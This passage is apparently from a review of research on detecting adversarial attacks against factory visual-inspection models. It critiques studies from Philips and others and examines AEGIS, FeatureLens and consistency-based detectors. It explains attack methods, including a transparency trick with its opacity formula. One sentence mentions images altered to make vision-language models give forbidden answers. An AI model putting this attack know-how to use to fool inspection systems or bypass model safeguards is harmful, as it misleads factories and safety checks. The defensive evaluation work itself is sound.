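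The attacks changed the images after preprocessing. The logo images had already been thresholded, and the shaver part images had already been through a filter that describes the picture by the direction of its edges.

Anastasiou and colleagues trained two discriminators for each attack on each collection, one giving a yes-or-no answer and one using the doubled labels described earlier. That makes at least 40 discriminators, each tested only on the attack it was trained on.

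### What the discriminators achieved

The study shows the discriminators' accuracy in charts and gives no percentages in the text. It describes accuracy on the shaver parts as high, and gives PGD as an example of an attack the discriminator could recognise.

Accuracy is hard to interpret here, especially for the six-label discriminator on the logos. About 76% of the prints are good, so a perfect attack detector that labelled every product "good" would score about 76%. A discriminator that labelled every product correctly but guessed whether the image had been attacked would score about 50%, despite being useless as a detector. A factory would need to know these two abilities separately, but a single accuracy figure combines them.

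The study gives no false alarm rate either, and the collections are too small to establish a low one. Even zero false alarms on all 592 clean shaver images would only show that the rate is below about 0.5%, which could still mean 500 false alarms a day on the example line.

The text also contradicts itself about NewtonFool and the Carlini and Wagner attacks. It first reports that they had no notable effect on the model's performance on the logos, but then describes their effect on accuracy as high and concludes that the discriminator could not restore accuracy to anywhere near its original level.

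Both statements could be true if they refer to different models. Carlini and Wagner's method usually runs for hundreds or thousands of steps, so five steps may often have been too few to fool the inspection model. The attacked copies would then be almost identical to the originals and would be hard for a discriminator to tell apart. If a failed attack returned the original image unchanged, the training set would contain identical images with opposite labels. If so, the attacks that the discriminator missed were harmless, and the study barely tested the faint attacks that would matter most.

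### The attacks were far from faint

A budget of 0.3 allows changes that anyone would notice. Anastasiou and colleagues describe the logo images attacked with PGD as very noisy, with their resolution destroyed, so a discriminator should detect them easily.

The FGSM budget of 1.0 covers the entire range from black to white. If the attack changed every pixel by that amount and cut off values outside the range, each pixel would become pure black or pure white depending only on the sign of the gradient, and nothing of the original photograph would remain. Yet the study describes FGSM's effect on the logo image as slight and much weaker than PGD's. Either the example image was made with a different budget, or the gradient was exactly zero at most pixels, which FGSM would then leave unchanged.

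The logo images may have made detection easier still, because any grey added after thresholding can reveal an attack. This is an inference from the order of the steps, and the study doesn't test it. PGD with a budget of 0.3 can lighten a black pixel to 0.3 or darken a white pixel to 0.7, so a discriminator could score very well by detecting grey alone. Clean images may also contain a few grey pixels, since resizing a thresholded image can blur the edges of the letters, but there would be far fewer of them.

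This would be easy to check by counting the grey pixels in each image and comparing the results with the discriminator's. If the count did just as well, we could learn little from the logo results about products whose images retain grey pixels.

As a simple defence, the factory could threshold the image again just before the inspection model reads it. Every pixel that had moved by 0.3 or less would return to its original black or white, which would completely remove the PGD, BIM and Square Attack perturbations. An attacker would then have to flip pixels from black to white.

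### Had the discriminator seen the same part before?

Anastasiou and colleagues used K-fold cross-validation, which divides the images into K groups, called folds, and tests the discriminator on each fold in turn after training it on the others. This is a sensible way to use a small collection, but if the original photograph of a part is in the training folds and its attacked copy is in the test fold, the discriminator is tested on a part it was trained on.

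The study doesn't state whether each original stayed in the same fold as its copy. Its description suggests that the researchers made the copies first and then divided the combined set. With five folds and a random split, about 80% of the test images would have their original or copy in the training set.

Splitting an original image and its attacked copy between the training and test sets would probably inflate the six-label accuracy and might even lower the yes-or-no accuracy. Suppose the discriminator has memorised a particular double print from a smudge beside the logo. When the attacked copy appears in the test, the smudge helps the discriminator label it "double print", even if it has learned little about what double prints have in common. This could matter a lot, because the collection has only 244 double prints. But the same smudge leads the discriminator to miss the tampering, because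 the original in the training set was clean. Keeping each original and its copy in the same fold would avoid the problem.

### Adversarial training and image cleaning

Anastasiou and colleagues also tested ways to restore the inspection model's accuracy. One was adversarial training. The others were four methods that clean the image before the model reads it:

- JPEG compression discards fine detail.
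- Spatial smoothing replaces each pixel with a typical value from the 3-by-3 square around it.
- Total variation minimisation rebuilds a smoother image from a random sample of the pixels.
- Feature squeezing reduces the number of grey levels.

Total variation minimisation recovered the most accuracy of the four in the two-class tests on the logos, and had a slight advantage on the shaver parts in the tests with all three product classes. Adversarial training generally did better than any of the four, but no defence handled every attack well.

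The comparison was unfair to feature squeezing. The researchers set it to 8 bits, which allows 256 grey levels. An ordinary greyscale image has only 256 levels to begin with, so the method would have changed almost nothing.

It is also unclear what the two classes were in the two-class tests. The study defines them as attacked and non-attacked, but it also reports the model's accuracy before any attack, when the attacked class would have been empty. The classes may instead have been good and faulty parts, in which case the results would show how well the model tells good parts from faulty ones rather than how well it detects attacks.

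*Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* (2023) summarises this line of work, which covered inspection tasks from Philips and from Iber-Oleff, a Portuguese maker of plastic components. It reports no clear pattern in which defences worked against which attacks, and says that adversarial training can be a robust solution despite its simplicity. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT*, a 2026 review, lists adversarial training among the most widely used defences. However, the gains were small for some simpler models, with retraining recovering about 6% for a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and 11% for a single decision tree.

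### Sorting shaver images without labels

The other Philips study tested detectors much simpler than a neural network. Rožanec and colleagues used 1,194 images of the decorative shaver part, some clean and some attacked with PGD. They don't give the number of each, but the total is close to twice 592, so these may be largely the same photographs plus attacked copies. They also don't give the attack's budget, but they report that people could easily see the difference between clean and attacked images.

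They described each image in three ways:

- An embedding, which is a list of internal values from ResNet-18, a network already trained on everyday photographs.
- A histogram, which counts the pixels at each of the 256 grey levels.
- The structural similarity between the image and a plain white one, which is a single number.

They calculated these for the whole image and for two strips, each 40 pixels wide. They then compared three methods. They trained logistic regression and CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, on images labelled as clean or attacked. K-means used no labels and divided the images into two groups by similarity.

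The study scored the methods with 2·|0.5 − AUROC|, which is 0 when the AUROC is 0.5 (guessing) and 1 when it is 0 or 1. Ignoring whether the AUROC is above or below 0.5 makes sense for K-means, which can split the images into the right two groups but can't tell which group was attacked.

K-means, which uses no labels, scored a perfect 1.0000 with all three descriptions, on both whole images and strips. Logistic regression scored at most 0.0228, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.511 or 0.489, and CatBoost scored at most 0.0181. On these figures, the two methods that use labels performed close to chance.

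That is very hard to believe. K-means assigns each image to the nearer of two centres, *a* and *b*. An image *x* is nearer to *a* when

2(*b* − *a*)·*x* < |*b*|² − |*a*|²

K-means with two clusters compares a weighted sum of the image's values with a threshold, which is the kind of rule that logistic regression learns. If K-means separated the images perfectly, logistic regression could have used the same rule, and the labels should have helped it find one. The result for CatBoost is even stranger, because when the only input is the structural similarity and the two groups don't overlap, a single threshold is enough to separate them.

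The labelled methods' scores are also suspiciously close to zero. Each test fold contained about 119 images. If half were attacked, random guessing would often give an AUROC about 0.05 above or below 0.5, which corresponds to a score of about 0.1. All 18 scores for the labelled methods were below 0.023, and the lowest was 0.0003. The models may have given nearly every image the same suspicion score, perhaps because of a programming error. Or the table may list a different quantity for these methods, such as an error measure for which lower values are better. Until someone repeats the experiment, these scores are poor evidence that supervised detectors fail on factory images.

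### Clusters and structural similarity

Rožanec and colleagues then tried DBSCAN, another method that needs no labels. It builds clusters from images that have at least ten neighbours within a set distance, and treats isolated images as outliers. Unlike K-means, it doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance. The table shows the results for whole images. Agreement is the adjusted Rand index, which is about 0 for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect match with the true labels.

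| Description | Clusters | Outliers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural similarity | 2 | 1 | 0.998 |
| Histogram | 1 | 621 | 0.902 |
| Embedding | 3 | 1,010 | 0.071 |

With structural similarity, DBSCAN put at most one image in the wrong place, and on the longer strip it made no mistakes at all.

Rožanec and colleagues call the histogram results unsatisfactory because DBSCAN found only one cluster. But about half the images are outliers and the agreement is high, so presumably one type of image formed the cluster and nearly all the images of the other type became outliers. If the two types are equally common, an agreement of 0.902 means that only about 2.5% of the images were in the wrong group, and on the longer strip this fell to about 1%. A factory might prefer this outcome, since a detector has to identify attacked images as unusual before they form a cluster of their own.

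DBSCAN clustered the embeddings poorly, although K-means had separated the same kind of data perfectly. The distance limit of 0.3 was probably too strict for high-dimensional embeddings, because few images would have ten neighbours that close.

It may seem odd to compare a shaver part with a blank white image. The formula for structural similarity shows why it works. It combines brightness, contrast and shared structure, but a plain white image has no contrast or structure. For a small patch with average brightness *μ* and variance *σ*², the formula reduces to:

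similarity = (2*μ* + *C*₁)/(*μ*² + 1 + *C*₁) × *C*₂/(*σ*² + *C*₂)

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are small constants, usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 for images scaled from 0 to 1. The second factor shrinks as the patch gets rougher, so the measure responds strongly to noise. If the pixels on a smooth plastic surface typically vary by 0.01, the second factor is 0.90. If an attack randomly adds or subtracts 0.3 at each pixel, the factor falls to 0.01, which makes the attacked images very easy to detect.

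Structural similarity would fall to 0.45 with changes of 8/255 and to 0.85 with changes of 2/255. It might therefore detect fairly faint noise on a smooth and consistent part. But dust, a rougher batch of plastic or a noisier camera would also lower it. Rožanec and colleagues leave open whether the measure can detect less visible attacks.

Both clustering methods would also need changes before a factory could use them. K-means always makes two groups, so on a day without attacks it might divide the parts into slightly lighter and slightly darker ones and put half of production in the "attacked" group. DBSCAN found a second cluster because the collection contained hundreds of attacked images. Ten attacks among 100,000 parts would hardly form a cluster, so the factory would have to treat every outlier as suspicious, including parts with rare defects.

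### Circuit boards and electronic components

Research on other industrial images has similar gaps. *SHIELD-PCB* (Ghosh, Roy and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for a network that identifies 20 types of component on circuit boards. The images come from a public research collection, not a production line. The filter is an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual image tends to be separated from the rest after fewer splits than an ordinary one. Ghosh and colleagues trained the filter only on the inspection model's features for clean images, so it doesn't depend on examples of attacks.

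The paper tests the filter only against FGSM and doesn't state the attack's budget. It also gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. Instead, it reports how accurately the inspection model classified the images that the filter didn't flag. Accuracy was high for most component types, but this doesn't show that the filter works, because it could be removing images that are difficult to classify. Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 clean images, and a filter discards 200 images, including 80 of the misclassified ones. Accuracy on the remaining 800 rises from 90% to 97.5%, although the filter has caught no attacks and raised 200 false alarms.

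The inspection model had also been adversarially trained, so the results reflect the combined effect of two defences. The researchers split the images into training and test sets after adding rotated, flipped and brightened copies, so versions of the same component could end up in both sets, much like the twins in the Philips study. Ghosh and colleagues say the filter is at an early stage and acknowledge that sophisticated attacks could still fool the model.

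Li, Ota and colleagues (2020) tested an earlier detector on industrial images in *DeSVig*. When the inspection model labels an image "capacitor", a GAN generates a picture of a capacitor, and the detector checks whether the two match. It shrinks each to 8 by 8 pixels, marks every pixel as lighter or darker than average, and compares the patterns. A large mismatch suggests the label is wrong.

The detector reached an accuracy of 96% to 98% under three attacks, but only on MNIST digits. The study also used 1,000 pictures of electronic components, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, mainly to measure computing load and delay. The detector added about 2 milliseconds, compared with 20 to 60 for other defences.

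That speed would suit a production line, but the comparison is too coarse for the Philips logos. In an 8 by 8 version, each pixel would cover roughly 28 by 45 pixels of the original image. A few missing specks of ink would hardly change the pattern, so an interrupted print labelled "good" would probably pass.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The most recent detection results on industrial images concern a different type of attack, which uses transparency. Some image formats, such as PNG, store a transparency value for each pixel as well as its colour. Many models ignore this value, but screens use it to blend the pixel with the background. An attacker can therefore make a file that gives the model a different picture from the one a person sees on screen.

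Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual security defense for industrial inspection based on computer vision*, made a file that looked like a screw thread to people but like a cat to the model. If the model should read a brightness of *m* at some pixel and a person should see *p* against a white background, the attacker sets the pixel's opacity to:

*A* = (1 − *p*)/(1 − *m*)

For example, with *m* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.8, the opacity is 0.25. The screen then shows 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.8, which equals *p*. The trick works only if the model's picture is at least as dark as the person's.

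The detector reconstructs both pictures and measures how different they are. It uses a fixed rule instead of learning from examples, so it is not a discriminator. Its AUROC was 0.998 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images. It caught 95.4% of the attacks and flagged 3.2% of the clean images, a false alarm rate that would mean about 3,200 false alarms a day on the example line. The paper also reports that the detector caught every attack with no false alarms, apparently in a separate test. Jiang and colleagues seem to have chosen the threshold that worked best on the 2,000 test images, the practice that Arp and colleagues warn against.

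The false alarms are puzzling because an ordinary photograph is completely opaque, so the two reconstructed pictures are identical and the difference between them is exactly zero. The clean images that triggered alarms must have contained some transparency. There is little reason for a factory camera to produce any, and the Philips logo images have only one brightness value per pixel. A production line that uses such images could reject every file with transparency instead of running a detector for this attack.

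Jiang and colleagues also tried the attack on images of welds, circuit boards and cracked steel. For each, they report how much the two pictures differed, but not how many attacks the detector caught or how often it raised a false alarm.

*An Integrated and Robust Vision System* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete inspection system for screw threads and tests it against three attacks. The system found 79% of defects without an attack, 13% with the transparency attack, and 37% with an attack that shifted the colours. With a patch, it found 84% but raised more false alarms.

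Fu and colleagues tested a similar detector only on the transparency attack and reported no detection rate. Its design can't catch the other two attacks, patches and colour shifts, because in those the model receives the same image that a person sees. They suggest adding checks on colour and on small areas of the image, and leave tests on real production lines to future work.

### What has nobody tried?

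No published study appears to have measured how often a discriminator catches faint perturbations on factory images at a stated budget and false alarm rate. The Philips studies used visible changes, and the transparency attack doesn't add faint noise to the model's input. Metzen and colleagues' detectors worked on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 1/255 to 4/255, but we don't know whether those results would carry over to plastic parts under constant lighting. Detection might well be easier because clean factory images vary so little. But the difference between a good part and a faulty one can also be tiny, so an attacker may need a smaller perturbation to change the classification.

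There also seems to be no test in which the attacker tried only to get faulty parts labelled "good". Such a test would be more useful than measuring overall accuracy, but it would need many more faulty parts than the 244 double prints in the Philips collection.

None of these experiments tested a detector over time either, by training it on one month's images and then counting its false alarms on the next month's, after the lamps had aged and a new batch of material had arrived. Without staging any attacks, a factory could run the detector silently beside the inspection model for a few weeks and have staff examine the parts it flagged.

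The experiments added perturbations to image files. None altered the printed part, the lighting or the signal from a working camera and then checked whether the attack survived preprocessing. Such a test would show how difficult the attack is for someone who can't already run software on the inspection server.

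## Do detectors catch attacks they were not trained on?

Detectors often catch new attacks that resemble the ones used in training. They usually do worse when a new attack changes the image in a different way, and some then do worse than guessing. A factory can't know in advance which attack it will face, so it needs test results on unfamiliar attacks as well as familiar ones. The evidence comes from public benchmarks and driving scenes, not from factories.

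### Why a detector may learn one attack's trace

Training reinforces any feature that helps a discriminator separate the clean images from the attacked copies. If every copy contains fine noise, the discriminator can separate them by measuring that noise alone. Once this brings the loss close to zero, further training changes very little, so the discriminator may never learn any other sign of tampering.

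Suppose a discriminator has in effect learned to measure the average difference between neighbouring pixels, and that this is 3 grey levels in a clean photograph. FGSM with a budget of 8/255 moves each pixel up or down by 8 levels. If the directions are random, half of all neighbouring pairs move in the same direction and keep their difference. The other half move in opposite directions, which changes their difference by 16 levels. The average rises from 3 to about 9.5, so a threshold of 6 easily separates clean images from attacked ones.

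Now suppose an attacker rotates a photograph by three degrees instead. The software calculates each new pixel by averaging several old ones, which smooths the picture slightly, so the average difference falls to perhaps 2.7. That is lower than for an untouched image, so the rotated image passes. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because any threshold low enough to flag the rotated image would flag clean images too.

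In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery* (2024), Wang, Li and colleagues tested an existing detector, EPSAD, on ImageNet pictures. Its AUROC was 0.9998 against BIM, which spreads noise over the whole image, but 0.1507 against Diff-PGD, which uses an image generator to make the changes look natural. The second score is far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Wang and colleagues attribute this to where the changes fall in the image. Attacks based on image generators tend to concentrate their changes on edges and prominent objects and leave the background almost unchanged. EPSAD's result against CDA supports this explanation: it still reached 0.967, and CDA also uses a generator but spreads its noise more widely.

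The trace can also depend on the model under attack. *Inference Time Evidences of Adversarial Attacks for Forensic on Transformers* (2023) measured how attacks on vision transformers, a newer type of network than the CNN, changed the balance between coarse and fine detail in images. Only FGSM at budgets of about 8/255 and 16/255 shifted that balance noticeably, and the changes it added were relatively coarse. A detector trained to find fine noise might therefore perform worse if the factory replaced its CNN with a transformer.

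### What counts as an unseen attack?

*NeuroTrace* (2026) trains a detector on a mixture of attacks and then tests it on each of them. The paper notes that this shows one detector can handle several attacks, but not that it can handle attacks it was not trained on. To test that, the paper trains on white-box attacks and tests on black-box attacks, then does the reverse.

Detection also depends on how much the new attack differs from those used in training. BIM is very similar to PGD, so it is hardly a new attack for a detector trained on PGD. Metzen and colleagues found that detectors transfer best between similar attacks. A factory could run a stricter test by leaving a whole family of attacks out of training, for example by training on noise and patches and testing on rotations.

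Even among attacks that add noise, a detector trained on some can miss others. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports results for detectors trained on FGSM and PGD and tested on four other attacks. One older detector caught 80% to 90% of the images from three of these attacks but only 51% from the fourth, Carlini and Wagner. The paper's own method caught at least 98% from each. If the test sets were evenly split between clean and adversarial images, the method's accuracy figures imply that it also flagged about 5% to 11% of clean images, which would be far too many for a production line.

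In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a detector on PGD and tested it on Flow, an attack that distorts the image by moving pixels instead of adding noise. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97, depending on the images and the model. When they trained the detector on Flow itself, the AUROC was above 0.99 in every case.

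That is a much smaller loss than the rotation example would suggest, probably because this detector measures how strongly an image matches a fixed set of general text descriptions, rather than looking for noise in the pixels. The model it protects links images with text. The detector calculates 43 numbers from the pattern of matches, including how much the pattern changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. An attack that misleads the model is likely to disturb this pattern, whether it adds noise or bends the image. An ordinary inspection CNN has no text descriptions to compare images with, so a factory couldn't copy the method directly.

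### Training on invented noise

Another approach is to train the detector on a wider range of noise than any single attack produces. Wang and colleagues attack some clean images with FGSM and subtract the originals to get 1,000 examples of noise. They calculate the mean of this noise and the covariance between its pixels. For every batch of training images, they shift these statistics at random and draw new noise from the resulting distribution. They keep only the noise that falls on edges within prominent parts of the picture, and add it to half of the clean images. The detector learns to tell that half from the unaltered half.

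At a budget of 4/255, the detector's AUROC was between 0.986 and 0.994 on eight attacks it was not trained on. On five attacks based on image generators, it was between 0.922 and 0.988. The detector took about 50 milliseconds per image, compared with about 4 seconds for EPSAD.

When the noise was not restricted to edges, the AUROC for Diff-PGD fell from 0.92 to 0.55, while the score for CDA hardly changed. The invented noise helped because it resembled the new attacks, and someone had to anticipate that resemblance. The detector caught stickers, glasses and masks on faces almost perfectly, but it was not tested on rotations.

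The paper also offers a theorem, which is less convincing than its experiments. According to the theorem, the noise from all attacks of a given type lies close together, so enough random variations on one attack will cover the rest. But the paper counts two kinds of noise as close if the distance between them is smaller than some positive number, which is true of any finite distance.

### The three stages of AEGIS

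AEGIS, the June 2026 system that supplied the error rates for the example line, combines a discriminator with two other stages.

Boughdiri and colleagues trained their discriminator as part of a GAN to sort images into six classes: clean, FGSM, PGD, patch, functional and geometric. They used labelled examples of all six classes.

In the next stage, the system makes ten slightly edited copies of the image. The edits include flips, small warps, brightness changes, blur, JPEG compression and covering a small area. The idea is that a clean image should keep its label under such edits, while an adversarial one often sits close to a boundary between labels and is easily knocked across it. An ordinary image classifier processes the original and the copies, and the system calculates five measures:

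- Flip score is the share of copies whose label differs from the original's.
- Inconsistency is the share of copies that disagree with the most common label among the copies.
- Early-layer similarity compares the original's values in an early layer of the classifier with the average for the copies. It is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.
- Mid-layer similarity does the same for a middle layer.
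- Entropy is the average of −Σ *p* log *p* over the copies, where *p* runs over the class probabilities. It is 0 when the classifier is certain and rises as the probabilities spread out.

Flip score and inconsistency can differ widely. Suppose the classifier labels the original "good" and all ten copies "interrupted print". The flip score is 1, because every copy's label differs from the original's, but the inconsistency is 0, because all the copies have the same label. If the classifier instead labels six copies "interrupted print", three "good" and one "double print", the flip score is 0.7 and the inconsistency is 0.4.

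The last stage is a small network that turns the five measures into a verdict and reports how uncertain it is. For each of the six classes it produces an amount of evidence *e*ᵢ, which can't be negative. The probability of a class and the overall uncertainty *u* are then:

*p*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ + 1)/*S*  and  *u* = *K*/*S*

Here *K* is the number of classes, 6, and *S* is the total evidence plus 6. With no evidence, *S* is 6, every class has a probability of 1/6 and *u* is 1. With 54 units of evidence, all for "clean", *S* is 60, the probability of "clean" is 0.92 and *u* is 0.1.

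If those 54 units were split equally between "clean" and "PGD", each would have a probability of 0.47, but *u* would still be 0.1 because it depends on the total evidence, not on how that evidence is divided between classes. *u* could be useful against new attacks, because an unfamiliar image should ideally produce little evidence for any class. The factory could send images with a high *u* to a person.

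### How AEGIS performed on new attacks

Boughdiri and colleagues measured the five AUROC scores given earlier on 10,000 clean images and five attacked versions of each. The table sets those scores beside results for attacks that they had left out of training:

| Attack | Used to train the discriminator? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Yes | 0.961 |
| PGD | Yes | 0.942 |
| Patch | Yes | 0.910 |
| Functional | Yes | 0.894 |
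| Geometric | Yes | 0.883 |
| PGD with rotation and scaling | Only separately | 0.865 |
| AutoAttack, Carlini and Wagner, DeepFool | No | about 0.84 to 0.86 |

Even this modest-looking drop could matter a great deal at the low false alarm rates a factory needs. If the suspicion scores for clean and attacked images follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.961 corresponds to catching about 57% of attacks at a false alarm rate of 1%, and an AUROC of 0.865 to about 22%. These figures are only rough guides because the paper gives no detection rates for the new attacks.

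The combined attack is a fairly easy test because the discriminator was trained on both of its component attacks. AutoAttack also overlaps with the training attacks, since it is a standard set of attacks that includes versions of PGD. The paper reports the results for AutoAttack, Carlini and Wagner, and DeepFool only as a range in the text and gives no details of how the tests were run.

The system's uncertainty hardly distinguished the new attack from familiar ones. The average entropy of its verdicts was 0.23 for clean images, between 1.12 and 1.45 for the five known attacks, and 1.48 for the new, combined attack. The paper reports an increase of 0.91 over known attacks, which doesn't match these figures. So high uncertainty would be a reasonable sign of an attack, but staff couldn't use it to tell a new kind from a known one.

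### Does the description of AEGIS add up?

The published algorithm runs the discriminator but never uses its output. The last stage receives only the five measures and produces the final result. If the published algorithm is complete, removing the discriminator should not change performance, yet the paper reports that removing it lowers the overall AUROC from 0.921 to 0.875.

Other parts of the paper describe the discriminator as a filter that rejects suspicious images early, so the tested software may have worked that way. If so, some of the system's success depends on a model trained on five attack families, and the system would be less suited to new attacks than its design suggests.

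The description of the last stage's training is also puzzling. Boughdiri and colleagues state that they trained it only on clean images, but it sorts images into six classes. A network trained only on clean images cannot learn which pattern of measures indicates a patch and which indicates PGD. It could learn what normal images look like and flag the rest, but that would give only a yes-or-no answer. Presumably the training included attacked images at some point, or the class names came from the discriminator.

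All seven rows of the table above would be tests on attacks the stage hadn't seen if it learned from clean images alone, but only the last two would be if it learned from the five known families.

The tests that remove one part at a time raise similar questions. Removing the edited copies lowered AUROC by only four points, although none of the five measures can be calculated without them. Replacing the last stage with an ordinary softmax classifier caused the largest drop, to 0.858. A version described as having no defence still reached 0.802, and the paper doesn't explain how that version detected attacks.

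Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on a production line. The main test used public images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a smaller trial at 128 by 128 gave an AUROC of 0.897. The paper gives no perturbation budget, so we don't know how faint the attacks were. The tests included no printed patches. The paper describes the system as suitable for real-time use but says speed was not measured, and each image needs eleven passes through the classifier. The comparison with rival detectors is a table of which features each one has, with no scores.

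A factory would also have to choose its own harmless edits. A flipped photograph of a dog still shows a normal dog, but a flipped logo is a mirror image that the inspection model was never trained on. Covering a small area could hide some ink and make a good print look very like an interrupted one. The edits used for AEGIS might therefore make many clean logos look unstable.

### Fifty-one measurements of the image

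*FeatureLens* (December 2025), the detector mentioned earlier, uses 51 features of the image itself. Nine describe how the image's energy is divided between coarse and fine detail. Another 39 describe how sharply brightness changes and in which directions, including a count of edges in each of 36 directions. Two measure edge density and texture strength, and the last compares the image with a reference set of normal ones. The classifier has at most about 30,000 parameters.

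When the training and test attacks were the same, accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.85%. In the paper's other tests, each detector was trained on one of four sources of attacked images and tested on the others. The sources were FGSM, PGD, the Carlini and Wagner attack, and DAmageNet, a ready-made collection of altered ImageNet pictures. The lowest accuracy was 86.17%, for a small neural network trained on Carlini and Wagner attacks and tested on DAmageNet.

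The AUROC in that test was 0.992. The detector still ranked nearly all the attacked images above the clean ones, but its threshold was wrong for the new attack. If the detector passed almost every clean image, an accuracy of 86.17% on a balanced test means it missed about 28% of the attacks. A lower threshold would have caught many of them. This is encouraging for a factory that sets the threshold from its own clean images.

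The paper calls the version based on decision trees the best overall, with an average accuracy of 95.2% on new attacks. But in its results table, a support vector machine, another conventional classifier, averaged 96.9%, with a slightly lower AUROC. Both averages slightly overstate accuracy on new attacks because they include a mixed test set that contains some images from the training attack. The paper also says it kept DAmageNet for testing only, but it reports results for detectors trained on it.

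A bigger limitation is that the four sources are too alike. The paper tested no rotations or patches, so the good results show only transfer between different kinds of noise. It also tested images altered to make AI models that accept pictures give forbidden answers. Accuracy was 98% when the alterations had no limit and 87% at a budget of 16/255, which is still a fairly strong perturbation. It isn't clear whether the detector had trained on some of these images.

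The mathematical argument in *FeatureLens* doesn't fill this gap. It proves that a straight boundary can separate a clean image from its own attacked copy if their features differ enough, but a straight boundary can separate any two distinct points. A detector needs one boundary that works for all images, including those for which it has no clean original.

Edge directions could be more useful on a production line than they were in these tests. Edges in everyday photographs point in all directions, but a logo in a fixed position produces nearly the same counts of each edge direction every time, so even a small tilt might change them noticeably. The classifier would still have to learn that a tilt is suspicious, and it can't learn that from examples of noise.

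### Students that imitate a teacher

Rojas's master's thesis at Leiden University, *Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (2025), adapts a defect-inspection method that is trained only on clean images.

The teacher is a network that has already learned to classify images. Rojas used the same network and weights as the classifier under attack. Ten smaller networks, the students, learn to reproduce the teacher's internal values for each small area of a clean image. They should do this well on new clean images. An attack has to change the teacher's internal values to change its classification, and students trained only on clean images should fail to reproduce the changed values.

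The detector measures two things. The error *e* is the average squared difference between the students' values and the teacher's, and the spread *v* is how much the students disagree with one another. It puts both on a common scale and adds them:

score = (*e* − *μ*ₑ)/*σ*ₑ + (*v* − *μ*ᵥ)/*σ*ᵥ

Each *μ* is the average for clean images and each *σ* is the standard deviation. If an image's error is three standard deviations above average and its spread is two above, it scores 5. A typical clean image scores about 0.

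The table shows results against PGD, on the scale used earlier for the class-conditional GAN detector (0.2 is perfect and 0.02 is guessing).

| Images | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| SVHN | 0.106 | 0.185 | 0.199 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.167 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| ImageNet | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.068 | 0.179 |

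The detector was perfect on handwritten digits but close to chance on ImageNet until the noise became obvious. PGD had already reduced the ImageNet classifier's accuracy to zero at 4/255, so the detector missed attacks that fooled the classifier every time. Rojas suggests that more varied images make the teacher harder to imitate, and that larger students might help.

Training only on clean images did not make the student-teacher detector consistently better at catching PGD than a detector that had learned from another attack. Rojas compared it with a method that measures how far the classifier's internal values lie from their averages for clean images, and that uses FGSM examples to decide how much weight to give each layer. Against PGD at 8/255, this method scored 0.167 on CIFAR-10 and 0.154 on ImageNet, well above the student-teacher detector. On SVHN, the student-teacher detector scored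 higher, at 0.185 against 0.157. FGSM and PGD are similar attacks, so the order might change with a rotation or a patch, which the thesis didn't test.

Rojas also used FGSM images to choose the best version of the students during training, so the detector was not completely independent of attacks. Rojas describes this step as useful but not necessary.

It is hard to say which row of the table best indicates how this detector would perform in a factory. Photographs of one plastic part from a fixed camera vary far less than ImageNet pictures. But MNIST digits have a pure black background, where even faint noise stands out, and the ordinary noise of a real camera might hide the changes made by an attack. Like other detectors trained only on clean images, this one would need untampered images of faulty parts in its training set.

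### Two models that should agree

A perturbation made to fool one model may affect another differently. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, use this to check images from car cameras at the chipmaker Qualcomm. One model draws a box around each object and names it. The other traces each object's outline and names it too. The detector counts a match when both models find an object in roughly the same place and give it the same name. The consistency score is:

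*C* = 2 × matches/(*N*₁ + *N*₂)

*N*₁ and *N*₂ are the numbers of objects each model finds. If one model finds 12 objects, the other finds 8, and 6 objects match, *C* is 0.6. The detector flags the image if *C* falls below a threshold. It needs no attacked images for training, although someone has to choose the threshold and the two models.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 driving scenes attacked with PGD at a budget of 16/255. Every pair had an AUROC above 0.85, most were above 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. The best pairs had similar designs, even though an attack on one model would be expected to fool a similar model in the same way. The attack carried over, but it made the two models detect different numbers, sizes and types of objects that weren't there, so their outputs didn't match.

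The digital tests used only PGD, so they show that the detector works without training on attacks, but not that it works equally well against all of them. In the one physical test, a car approached a printed stop sign designed to fool the box-drawing model. That model missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres, but the outline model still found it, and the detector logged an alert. This is more evidence than exists for most of the other methods, though a single sign doesn't establish a detection rate.

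Detection was weaker at smaller budgets, where the attack also did less damage. A more selective attack could be harder to spot. The PGD attack ruined almost all of the target model's output, filling scenes with false objects. If an attacker instead hid one object out of ten from one model and left the rest alone, there would be 9 matches and *C* would be 18/19, or about 0.95. For one of the model pairs in the study, *C* averaged 0.91 on clean images, so this attack would look normal.

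That weakness matters less on a line that photographs one part at a time, because a single disagreement would bring the score down to 0. A factory could pair its inspection model with one that outlines the printed ink, and flag the part if the outline had a gap but the inspection model labeled it "good". Speed should not be a problem, since the two driving models together handled about 20 images a second. The factory would need people to trace the ink on many training images, which takes much longer than choosing one of three labels. If a tilted part led both models to the same wrong answer, the detector would raise no alarm.

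## Does detection hold against an attacker who knows about the detector?

Detection usually fails against an attacker who knows about the detector. Training the detector against such an attacker helps, but it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is real. Most of the detection rates given so far came from tests with a static attacker, who targets the inspection model and ignores the detector. An adaptive attacker tries to fool both at once. The attacks that Boughdiri and colleagues left out of AEGIS's training were new to the detector but not aimed at it, so they were not adaptive. The published tests with adaptive attackers seem to use only public benchmarks, so there is no direct evidence from factories.

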